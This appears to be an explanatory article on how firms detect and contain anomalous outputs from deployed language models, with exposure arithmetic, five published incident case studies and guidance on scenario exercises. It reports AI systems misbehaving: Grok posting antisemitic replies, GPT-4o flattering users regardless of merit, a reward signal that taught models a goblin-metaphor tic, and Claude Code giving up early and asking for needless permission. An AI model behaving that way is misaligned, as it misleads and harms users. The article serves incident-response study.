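# Detecting and responding to anomalous outputs from deployed AI systems

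## What is an anomalous output, and what does "in time" mean?

Firms run large language models, AI systems that produce text a word or part of a word at a time, as support agents, coding tools and search assistants, often for millions of people. Sometimes such a system starts giving odd answers, such as inserting Thai characters into an English reply or losing track of what the customer wrote a minute earlier. An *anomalous output* is an output that departs from what the system's operator intended or from the system's established behaviour, whether or not it does harm. The operator is the firm that runs the system and is responsible for it. Detecting and responding to such outputs is a young branch of incident response, the work internet firms do to notice, stop and repair failures in their services. Most of the tools come from incident response, where engineers built them for services whose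 failures are easy to see, but a language model can go badly wrong while every server runs normally.

### The parts of a deployed system

Several pieces of software produce an AI system's answer, and the model is only one of them. In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant, which answers questions about orders and refunds, how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The app's *product settings* determine how much of the earlier conversation is sent with her question and how long the model may reason before it replies. The firm puts a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that she never sees, before the conversation. A search step adds the shop's returns policy, which is the *retrieved data*. *Routing* software then picks one of many servers, which may differ in hardware and configuration. On that server, the *weights*, the billions of numbers that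 training produced, are used to calculate a probability for every possible next word, and the *sampling code* draws one word at random from the likelier candidates. The server repeats both steps until the answer is complete. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the sampling code considers only words whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, to exclude very unlikely words that would make no sense.

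A change in any of these parts can change the answers, so the shop's customers may get worse replies even if the weights are the same as last week. Anthropic's 2025 faults were in routing and in the code that picks words. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) traced another run of complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line about length, while the layer that runs the model was working as before.

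Faults can also come from the serving software, which loads the model's weights and does the arithmetic. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved bug reports from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving packages, in which quality fell but no error appeared. The causes were logic in the serving engine (30.6%), mistakes in how the package defined or configured a particular model (25.5%), low-level routines for the chips (24.5%) and rounding problems (19.4%). Because the causes are spread fairly evenly, an engineer who sees only the bad answer has little idea where to look. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds that retrieved text, training choices and the user's own context can combine to produce bad behaviour, so an investigation may narrow down the possible causes without finding a single defect.

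### Errors, drift and incidents

Every language model gets some things wrong, and a firm that deploys one accepts a certain rate of mistakes. Outputs become anomalous when the rate or kind of mistake departs from what the firm had accepted. A correct reply in the wrong language is also anomalous. Engineers who run online services mostly use *error* to mean a request that fails, so that the customer gets an error message or nothing. An anomalous output is usually not an error in this sense, because the customer gets a fluent reply.

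"Established behaviour" is not exactly fixed, because a model's answers can change even when its set-up doesn't. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) counts how many answers on standard tests flip between right and wrong when someone changes the set-up slightly or not at all. Rerunning the same model flipped 1.3% of the answers, using a different graphics chip flipped 2.7%, and compressing the weights to 4 bits each flipped 12.6%. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault. With the compressed weights, most of the flips cancelled out, 1,816 in one direction against 1,378 in the other, and the overall score on some 25,000 answers moved by less than two percentage points. Because so many changes can leave the average score almost the same, a steady score is only weak evidence that a model has no fault.

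*Drift* is a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's behaviour, rather than a sudden fault. Customers may start asking about a product that did not exist when the firm wrote its system prompt, or the replies may grow more alike. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive measurements while output diversity shrank by a factor of 6.5, so monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

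An *incident* is a fault or run of anomalous outputs serious enough to need an organised response. Other definitions exist, which matters when comparing published counts. *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* (Taylor, 2019), a Google engineer's guide for cloud customers, limits the term to events that hurt users enough that they "notice and care", which excludes faults nobody has noticed yet. *Expect the unexpected* (Kumakaw), a talk from Google's Trust & Safety team, distinguishes AI incidents, which concern the model's output and logic, from cybersecurity incidents, which concern the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the public definitions. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive,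 also includes near misses. If the support assistant quoted a wrong refund deadline to 1,000 customers and none of them acted on it, the shop would probably call that an incident, but it would not count as one under the EU AI Act.

### Why the servers look healthy

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, recommends that engineers watch four quantities above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (the share that fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). As engineers usually measure them, none depends on what the reply means. A server needs about the same time and computing power to produce a thirty-word reply with the wrong refund deadline as one with the right deadline, and it returns the web's standard success code, 200, in either case.

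This gap existed before chatbots. Google's definition of errors includes a success code "coupled with the wrong content", and according to the chapter, only an end-to-end test of the system will catch such an error. An engineer can write that test for an ordinary web page because she knows what the page should contain, but a chatbot customer can ask a new question for which nobody has written down the right answer.

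In a clear example from Gu and colleagues, a bug in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common test by nearly 30% without any error or warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. For the same question about the cost of a food order, the model's answer was $29 on a reference package and $100 on the faulty one, with equally neat arithmetic both times.

Monitoring the style of the replies can also mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from the fact that a deployed system has no running measure of its own accuracy. In one of its experiments, GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, got 61% of answers right in the first five turns of a long dialogue and 8% in turns 81 to 100. Over the same stretch, a measure of the model's stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor that treated stability as quality would have recorded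 an improvement.

Two studies give figures for how common such faults are. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified 14.5% of the severe incidents in Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 as "invalid inference", where the service returns a bad result without an error. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classifies 33.9% of the failures reported by users of open-source models as "generation quality anomaly". The two populations are too different to compare. Both figures are probably low, if anything, because they leave out faults that nobody recognised, and a silent fault is more likely than a crash to go unrecognised.

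### How a fault looks from outside

What a firm notices, and when, depends a good deal on how the answers look to customers. Faults take four outward forms:

- Sudden and glaring: from one hour to the next the replies turn to gibberish, and complaints pour in.
- Intermittent: a small share of requests go wrong and the rest are fine, so two customers with the same question tell opposite stories.
- Slow: quality slips a little each week, and no day looks worse than the day before.
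- Welcomed by users: the assistant begins to flatter customers or agree with whatever they say, and its ratings go up.

A fault can pass from one form to another, as when an intermittent one spreads until nobody can miss it.

### Counting the answers that get through

Suppose the support assistant gives 200,000 answers a day and an update makes 0.8% of them faulty, or 1,600 a day. The *fault rate* is the proportion of answers that are faulty while the fault is active, so here it is 0.8%. In August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic initially sent the same share of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, though the misrouted requests may not all have produced bad answers.

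*Time to detect* runs from the start of the fault to the moment the firm recognises it. *Time to contain* runs from that recognition to the moment customers stop receiving faulty outputs. *Exposure* is the number of faulty outputs that reach customers before containment. With both times in days:

exposure = answers per day × fault rate × (time to detect + time to contain)

| Time to detect plus time to contain | Calculation | Exposure |
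|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,600 × 2/3 | about 1,070 |
| 4 days | 1,600 × 4 | 6,400 |
| 30 days | 1,600 × 30 | 48,000 |

*Are your SLOs realistic* (Sachto, 2022), another guide from Google, divides an outage in much the same way and treats the sum of the two times as the period in which users are unhappy. It counts detection as ending when a person learns of the problem, and it includes technical delays. If the logs take five minutes to arrive, every alert that relies on them comes five minutes late. Recognition by the firm is a stricter test. If a support clerk reads a complaint but attributes it to one unhappy customer, a person has learned of the problem, but detection is not complete because the firm has not recognised it.

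The end of an incident can mean either containment or repair. Customers are out of danger once the faulty answers stop, even if engineers need another month to find the cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't formally define them, so the "end" could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

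Each hour spent detecting a fault lets through as many faulty answers as each hour spent containing it, but detection can take much longer. If staff take three days and twenty hours to recognise the support assistant's fault and four hours to contain it, about 6,130 of the 6,400 faulty answers occur before detection, and halving the containment time would prevent 133. Engineers have long done similar sums in minutes. For example, Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy* estimates the loss from a risk by how often it occurs and how long recovery takes. Minutes suit a service that is either up or down, but an assistant that is wrong 0.8% of the time is never down, so it makes more sense to count answers.

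The formula assumes steady traffic and a constant fault rate, but real faults do not always fit these assumptions. Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. At that rate, the support assistant would give 32,000 faulty answers in a day, as many as in twenty days at 0.8%. When the rate changes, one has to calculate the number of faulty answers for each period separately and add them up.

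Exposure is also a count of answers, not people. If faults occur at random, a customer who receives ten answers has about a 7.7% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If faults cluster in particular conversations, as they tended to in Anthropic's case, fewer customers get bad answers, but those who do get them repeatedly.

Detection comes "in time" if exposure stays within a limit that the firm has set. The *detection budget* is the longest time to detect that respects this limit. The limit has to reflect how much harm an answer can do to someone who believes it, as well as the number of answers. A stray foreign character in 48,000 replies is a nuisance, while one reply that tells a customer a recalled battery is safe to charge could start a fire. Microsoft contrasts inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia, and advises firms to weigh the field of use, the people affected and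 the content of the output as well as the number of records. Volume still matters for mild errors. A refund deadline that is wrong by two days hardly harms one customer, but 48,000 such answers could cost many people money.

Firms can also reduce exposure by controlling how they release changes. In a *canary release*, the firm gives a new version to a small share of customers before the rest and compares the results. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is only 1%. A 5% canary of the support assistant's bad update would produce 80 faulty answers a day instead of 1,600. In a *shadow deployment*, which is close to what Google calls traffic teeing, the new version runs on copies of real requests and customers never see its answers, so exposure is zero. *Rollback* means returning the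 service to an earlier version. It shortens the time to contain because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it works only if a change to the system caused the fault. It would not fix faulty graphics chips, which Chen and colleagues note can also turn answers to gibberish.

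## How quickly were past cases noticed, and by whom?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published accounts of faults in their own systems with enough dates to estimate how long detection took. The five cases they cover lasted from 16 hours to several months. A company explaining an embarrassing failure has reason to make itself look quick, so it is useful to be able to check some of these accounts against what journalists and users recorded.

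### Grok, July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model brought retired instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. According to xAI, it noticed the replies the next morning and disabled Grok after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. If "morning" means before noon, xAI took at most 13 hours to notice the problem and at least three more to disable Grok.

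xAI found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops. One of the offending lines encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, an instruction to match the tone produces extremist replies. xAI says that it "observed" these replies, which leaves open whether a monitor, an employee or an angry user spotted them first. Detection was unusually easy in any case, because anyone on X could read the faulty answers.

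Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the official account a flimsy excuse. Musk had openly positioned Grok as a political counterweight to ChatGPT, and Grok 4's reasoning traces showed the model searching for Musk's posts on contested topics. The revised instructions still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided it could substantiate them.

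The retired instructions can explain why the replies changed overnight, but they explain less well why the model reacted so strongly to such a slight cue. Outsiders can't check the reason because xAI published its prompts but little about its training. Sixteen hours is a fair figure for the acute episode, but if The Decoder is right about the deeper cause, the underlying behaviour started earlier and xAI had not fully recognised it as a fault.

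### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it was more likely to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

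Users complained right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By April 26, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). That was a day before OpenAI, by its own account, decided that it had a problem.

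The sycophancy came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

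The update had passed nearly every check. It met the firm's safety bar and did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the firm compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in this test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But an A/B test that measures approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning approval, because the result improves as the fault gets worse. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

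Before each release, experienced staff try out the new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and this was the only check that picked up the fault. Some testers said that this version felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the warning came before the general release, and management overruled it because the metrics were good.

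It is also unclear when the fault began. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, he and other executives received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations at the time and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

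Recognition took about three days if the fault was the HH update, and a month or more if it was the flattery in general. The rollback did not end the flattery, and the less validating GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't tie these cases to particular versions, but the cases show that counting answers is a poor way to measure harm here.

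### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic had three faults at once, which made each harder to see. The first was a misrouting bug that, from August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers the firm was setting up for extremely long prompts. After engineers made a routine change on August 29 to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so a customer sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it took until September 16 to reach all of its own platform and until September 18 to reach customers on Amazon's cloud.

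When a fault grows, as this bug did, a large share of the faulty answers can come in the last few days. If the support assistant had the same fault, it would give 38,400 faulty answers over the 24 days at 0.8%. Anthropic gives only the peak rate for the next six days, but if the average rate was above 3.2%, those six days would add more faulty answers than the previous 24.

The second fault, output corruption, began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A setting meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of them, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

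Anthropic seems to have caught the output corruption quickly on Opus 4.1 and slowly on Sonnet 4. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Willison, quotes a notice from the firm that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for some requests for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to August 28, before a rollback. The later postmortem gives the same dates for the output corruption on Opus 4.1, so both probably describe the same fault. The corruption continued on Sonnet 4 until September 2.

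The third fault was in a step called *top-k*, which finds the most probable candidates for the next word. Sorting them all takes time because a large model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate method instead. This method should only make mistakes among very unlikely words, but a bug in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most probable word. For example, if the support assistant is about to write that a customer has 30 days to return her shoes and the method drops "30", the server picks a less likely number and the sentence reads just as well.

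An earlier workaround had hidden the top-k bug for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes vanished when the output's randomness was set to zero, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding: some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different words first. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a proper fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the top-k bug. That bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the change on the small model Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug.

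Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. On September 9, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic described it on the status page *Model output quality* (2025) and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped identify and isolate the bugs. It also told The Decoder that user feedback had helped it prioritise the incidents (*Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*).

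Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before a release, and deploys to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not look at the bad answers. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, because the change was routine.

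### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 also had three separate causes, but this time none lay in the model or the servers. One was a change on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic had tested the change and found slightly lower intelligence on most tasks in exchange for much shorter waits, and it explained its reasons to users in the product. The outputs still count as anomalous because they departed from the tool's established behaviour, but the change was deliberate, so a monitor looking for malfunctions would have found none. Users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent, which showed Anthropic that they valued the trade-off differently. It first responded by making the effort setting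 easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days.

A bug appeared in Claude Code on March 26. When a customer returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and cost, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the tool displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers took over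 a week to find and confirm the cause, and the bug lasted 15 days.

This bug probably showed up in ordinary metrics. Deleting the reasoning prevented the servers from reusing stored work from the previous turn, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Customers reported the two symptoms separately, and it was not obvious that they were related.

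The last change was a system prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. It went live on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in evaluation results. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after it went live. An internal test found this fault, but Anthropic ran it only because customers had been complaining about other problems since March.

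From outside, the three changes looked like one long decline with no clear pattern. At least one of them was in effect throughout the period from March 4 to April 20, except for the six days from April 10 to April 16. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, a customer, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions. Cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a different change, in which Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not list that change as a cause, so if its list is complete, Laurenzo correctly noticed that the tool had got worse but misidentified the reason.

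### The goblin habit, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's models gradually started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This is the mildest of the five cases and took the longest to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further at the time.

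The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked it to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then looked at how it had trained the Nerdy personality, which involved a reward signal that scored how well an answer fitted that style. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the signal tended to score the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, but the model learned to produce them because they raised the reward.

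That explains the mentions among Nerdy users, but a third of the mentions came from everyone else. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them, which suggests that the habit had spread to the model's general style. The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models write during training as examples for later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

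OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

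No evaluation had dropped and no training metric had spiked at any point. The case shows that measuring an anomaly is different from recognising a fault, since OpenAI had the numbers in November but found the cause about four months later. The delay did customers almost no harm because a stray goblin does little damage. But a more harmful habit could presumably spread in the same way, and the next model might already have learned it by the time anyone traced it.

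### Who noticed first

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Cause | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. | Not stated; the replies were public on X | Morning of July 8 | July 8, about 3 p.m. | Retired instructions back in use | None named by xAI |
| GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | Testers' unease before release; complaints by April 26 | April 27 | Prompt change April 27; rollback April 28–29 | New reward signal combined with other changes | Offline and safety evaluations, A/B test |
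| Claude | August 5, 25 and 26, 2025 | User reports, early August | Late August to September | August 28 to September 18, depending on bug and platform | Routing error, misconfigured servers, compiler bug | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, canary groups |
| Claude Code | March 4, March 26 and April 16, 2026 | User reports, early March | April | April 7, 10 and 20 | Lower default effort, deleted reasoning, length limit | Code review, automated tests, staff use, evaluations |
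| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | Complaints about tone; one researcher's hunch | March 2026 | Partial, from March 2026 | Reward signal for the Nerdy style | Evaluations and training metrics |

None of the accounts attributes the first warning to an automated alarm. xAI doesn't say how it noticed Grok's replies, but in the other four cases the warning came from people reading answers. They were mostly customers, though OpenAI's own staff also noticed the GPT-4o and goblin problems early. Except with Grok, most of the delay came after someone had noticed, because the firms lacked a way to tell whether the warning was real. Anthropic received complaints within days of the first fault in both of its cases, and OpenAI's testers had raised doubts about GPT-4o before its general release.

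It is easy to judge firms too harshly for being slow to act on user complaints. A firm with millions of users always has some who are convinced that the model was better last month, and Willison (2026) remarks that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Willison thought it notable that two months of complaints about Claude Code had "real problems" behind them. In hindsight, complaints that preceded a real fault look like obvious warnings, but nobody writes a postmortem about complaints that came to nothing.

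Firms also have little reason to publish a long account of a fault that their monitoring caught on the first day, before anyone outside knew. They publish such accounts when the public is already angry. Five cases chosen this way can show how detection fails, but not how often.

### Do firms find only 5% of incidents themselves?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had revealed the other 456.

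The researchers started from 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned how firms oversee AI systems after release. They then screened out deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other irrelevant cases in several rounds. The remaining cases involve many kinds of AI system, in fields such as healthcare and policing, so they aren't a sample of chatbot faults. The researchers classified the incidents using the database's own entries, on matters such as how each incident came to light, and an automated keyword search of the reports. They list a comparison with expert judgement as future work, so the error rate of the classification is unknown. A newspaper may well not mention that a firm's monitoring had caught a fault before the story broke, and such a case could be put in the wrong group.

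In the study, 87.5% of incidents that firms detected themselves at least partly met the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. Part of this gap comes from how the incidents were coded. The coding used the method of detection as part of the evidence of monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as one where monitoring existed.

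A bigger problem with the 5% figure, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the database collects incidents that became public, and faults that firms catch and repair quietly seldom do. The figure is therefore the share of publicly known incidents that monitoring caught, not the share of all faults that it catches, which would be a *detection rate*.

Internal monitoring's share of public records can be very different from the share of faults it catches. Suppose it catches 800 of 1,000 faults and outsiders discover the other 200. If 10 of the 800 and 190 of the 200 reach the database, monitoring accounts for 10 of 200 records, or 5%, although it caught 80% of the faults. If both kinds were equally likely to become public, the same 5% would mean that monitoring had caught only one in twenty of the faults that anyone found. Faults that nobody notices appear in neither count, and including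 them would lower the true detection rate. With 480 incidents, sampling error puts the 5% figure between about 3% and 7%, but that range doesn't account for bias in what becomes public.

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days, which provides a rare chance to see how much a public database misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database, which is not limited to California, had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since companies must report even collisions too minor to make the news.

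The database did not track the monthly rises and falls either. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Late reporting could have explained this, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months, but the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the database reflects what the media consider newsworthy and underrepresents minor events. A support assistant that misquotes a refund deadline in 0.8% of its answers is probably even less newsworthy than a dented bumper, however quickly the shop finds the fault.

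## How do firms design scenarios of a model going wrong?

Public records are a poor guide to how often an AI system will fail, but a firm can prepare without knowing the frequency by using *scenario analysis*. Staff suppose that a particular fault has happened, trace hour by hour what it would do to the firm and its customers, and look for where the firm's defences would stop it. Operational-risk teams in banks do this for events such as a two-day failure of a payment system, and security teams do it for break-ins. Staff usually want an event that is "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to strain the firm and likely enough that managers can't dismiss it.

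A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a team doing scenario analysis assumes the event happens and estimates its consequences. The shop might put the chance of its support assistant misquoting refund deadlines at 2% a year, but it can't infer from that how long the fault would last. It can use both estimates when budgeting. If the team estimates the loss at $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, which the shop can compare with the price of a monitor.

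In a *tabletop exercise*, staff talk through one scripted incident while a facilitator reveals new facts. A firm may analyse dozens of scenarios on paper and rehearse two or three. The rehearsal can expose problems that are hard to see on paper, such as an on-call engineer who doesn't know whom to phone.

### The steps

Designing a scenario for a language model involves seven steps, in roughly this order:

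1. Choose a service and a limit on harm. The service should be something customers rely on, such as answers about refunds, and not a component such as the model. The limit has to come first, because people who set it after seeing the result are tempted to set it just above the result.
2. Choose a fault by its symptoms. "The compiler drops the most probable word" is a cause. "Some fluent answers contain a wrong number" is a symptom, and many causes could produce it. Past incidents are the usual raw material.
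3. Set the fault rate and decide which customers the fault affects. A fault in 0.8% of answers looks very different if all of them go to customers who write in Polish, because the staff who read English complaints see nothing.
4. Decide how news of the fault arrives. It could come from an alarm, a complaint, a journalist or a supplier. A script that opens with an alarm skips the part that firms have found hardest, since in most of the published cases the first warning came from people reading answers.
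5. Write timed disclosures, which exercise designers call *injects*. Each is a fact with a clock time. Some should be misleading, because real incidents are full of coincidences, like the unrelated experiments that obscured a bug in Claude Code.
6. Name who may stop the service, who deputises at night, and how much evidence they need before they act.
7. Score the result. The main score is exposure compared with the limit, with time to detect and time to contain recorded separately. A general feeling that the session went well is not a score.

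### Published designs

Most published material on AI incidents comes from security specialists, and most of it assumes an attacker. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private firms on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. In a second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. It published it as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025.

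CISA wanted its AI tabletop exercises to go beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents. But three of the four objectives in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern sharing information between firms and governments, and none mentions a model that goes wrong by itself. Sharing information is worth practising for an attack, because the same attacker may try another firm, but it helps less when a firm's own update has broken its assistant.

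The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists model drift and nonsensical outputs in its summary as types of incident, alongside data poisoning and model theft. But its chapter on understanding incidents sorts them largely by method of attack. All six sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data and the abuse of cloud credentials, so none covers model drift.

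The framework's table of roles is still useful for step six. It makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer responsible for doing it, with legal staff consulted and communications staff informed. The table is only an example for firms to adapt, and a firm that adopts it should decide whether the engineer must wait for legal staff when an incident happens at night.

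The emphasis on attackers poorly matches the record of public incidents. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure may overstate today's share, because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before attacks on chatbots became common, and come from media reports, which may miss attacks that firms kept quiet. But even if the true share today were half as large, exercises that feature only attackers would leave out nearly half of all incidents.

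In-Q-Tel's own tabletop exercise is a 60-minute role-play about a malfunction. A data scientist discovers bias in a tool for spotting deepfakes, which people are using to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. Nobody has attacked the tool, so the participants have no intruder to expel and must decide how far to trust it. Brennen argues that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a plan, written before deployment, for what to do with it in the meantime. The exercise is a limited test of detection because it begins after an expert has found the fault.

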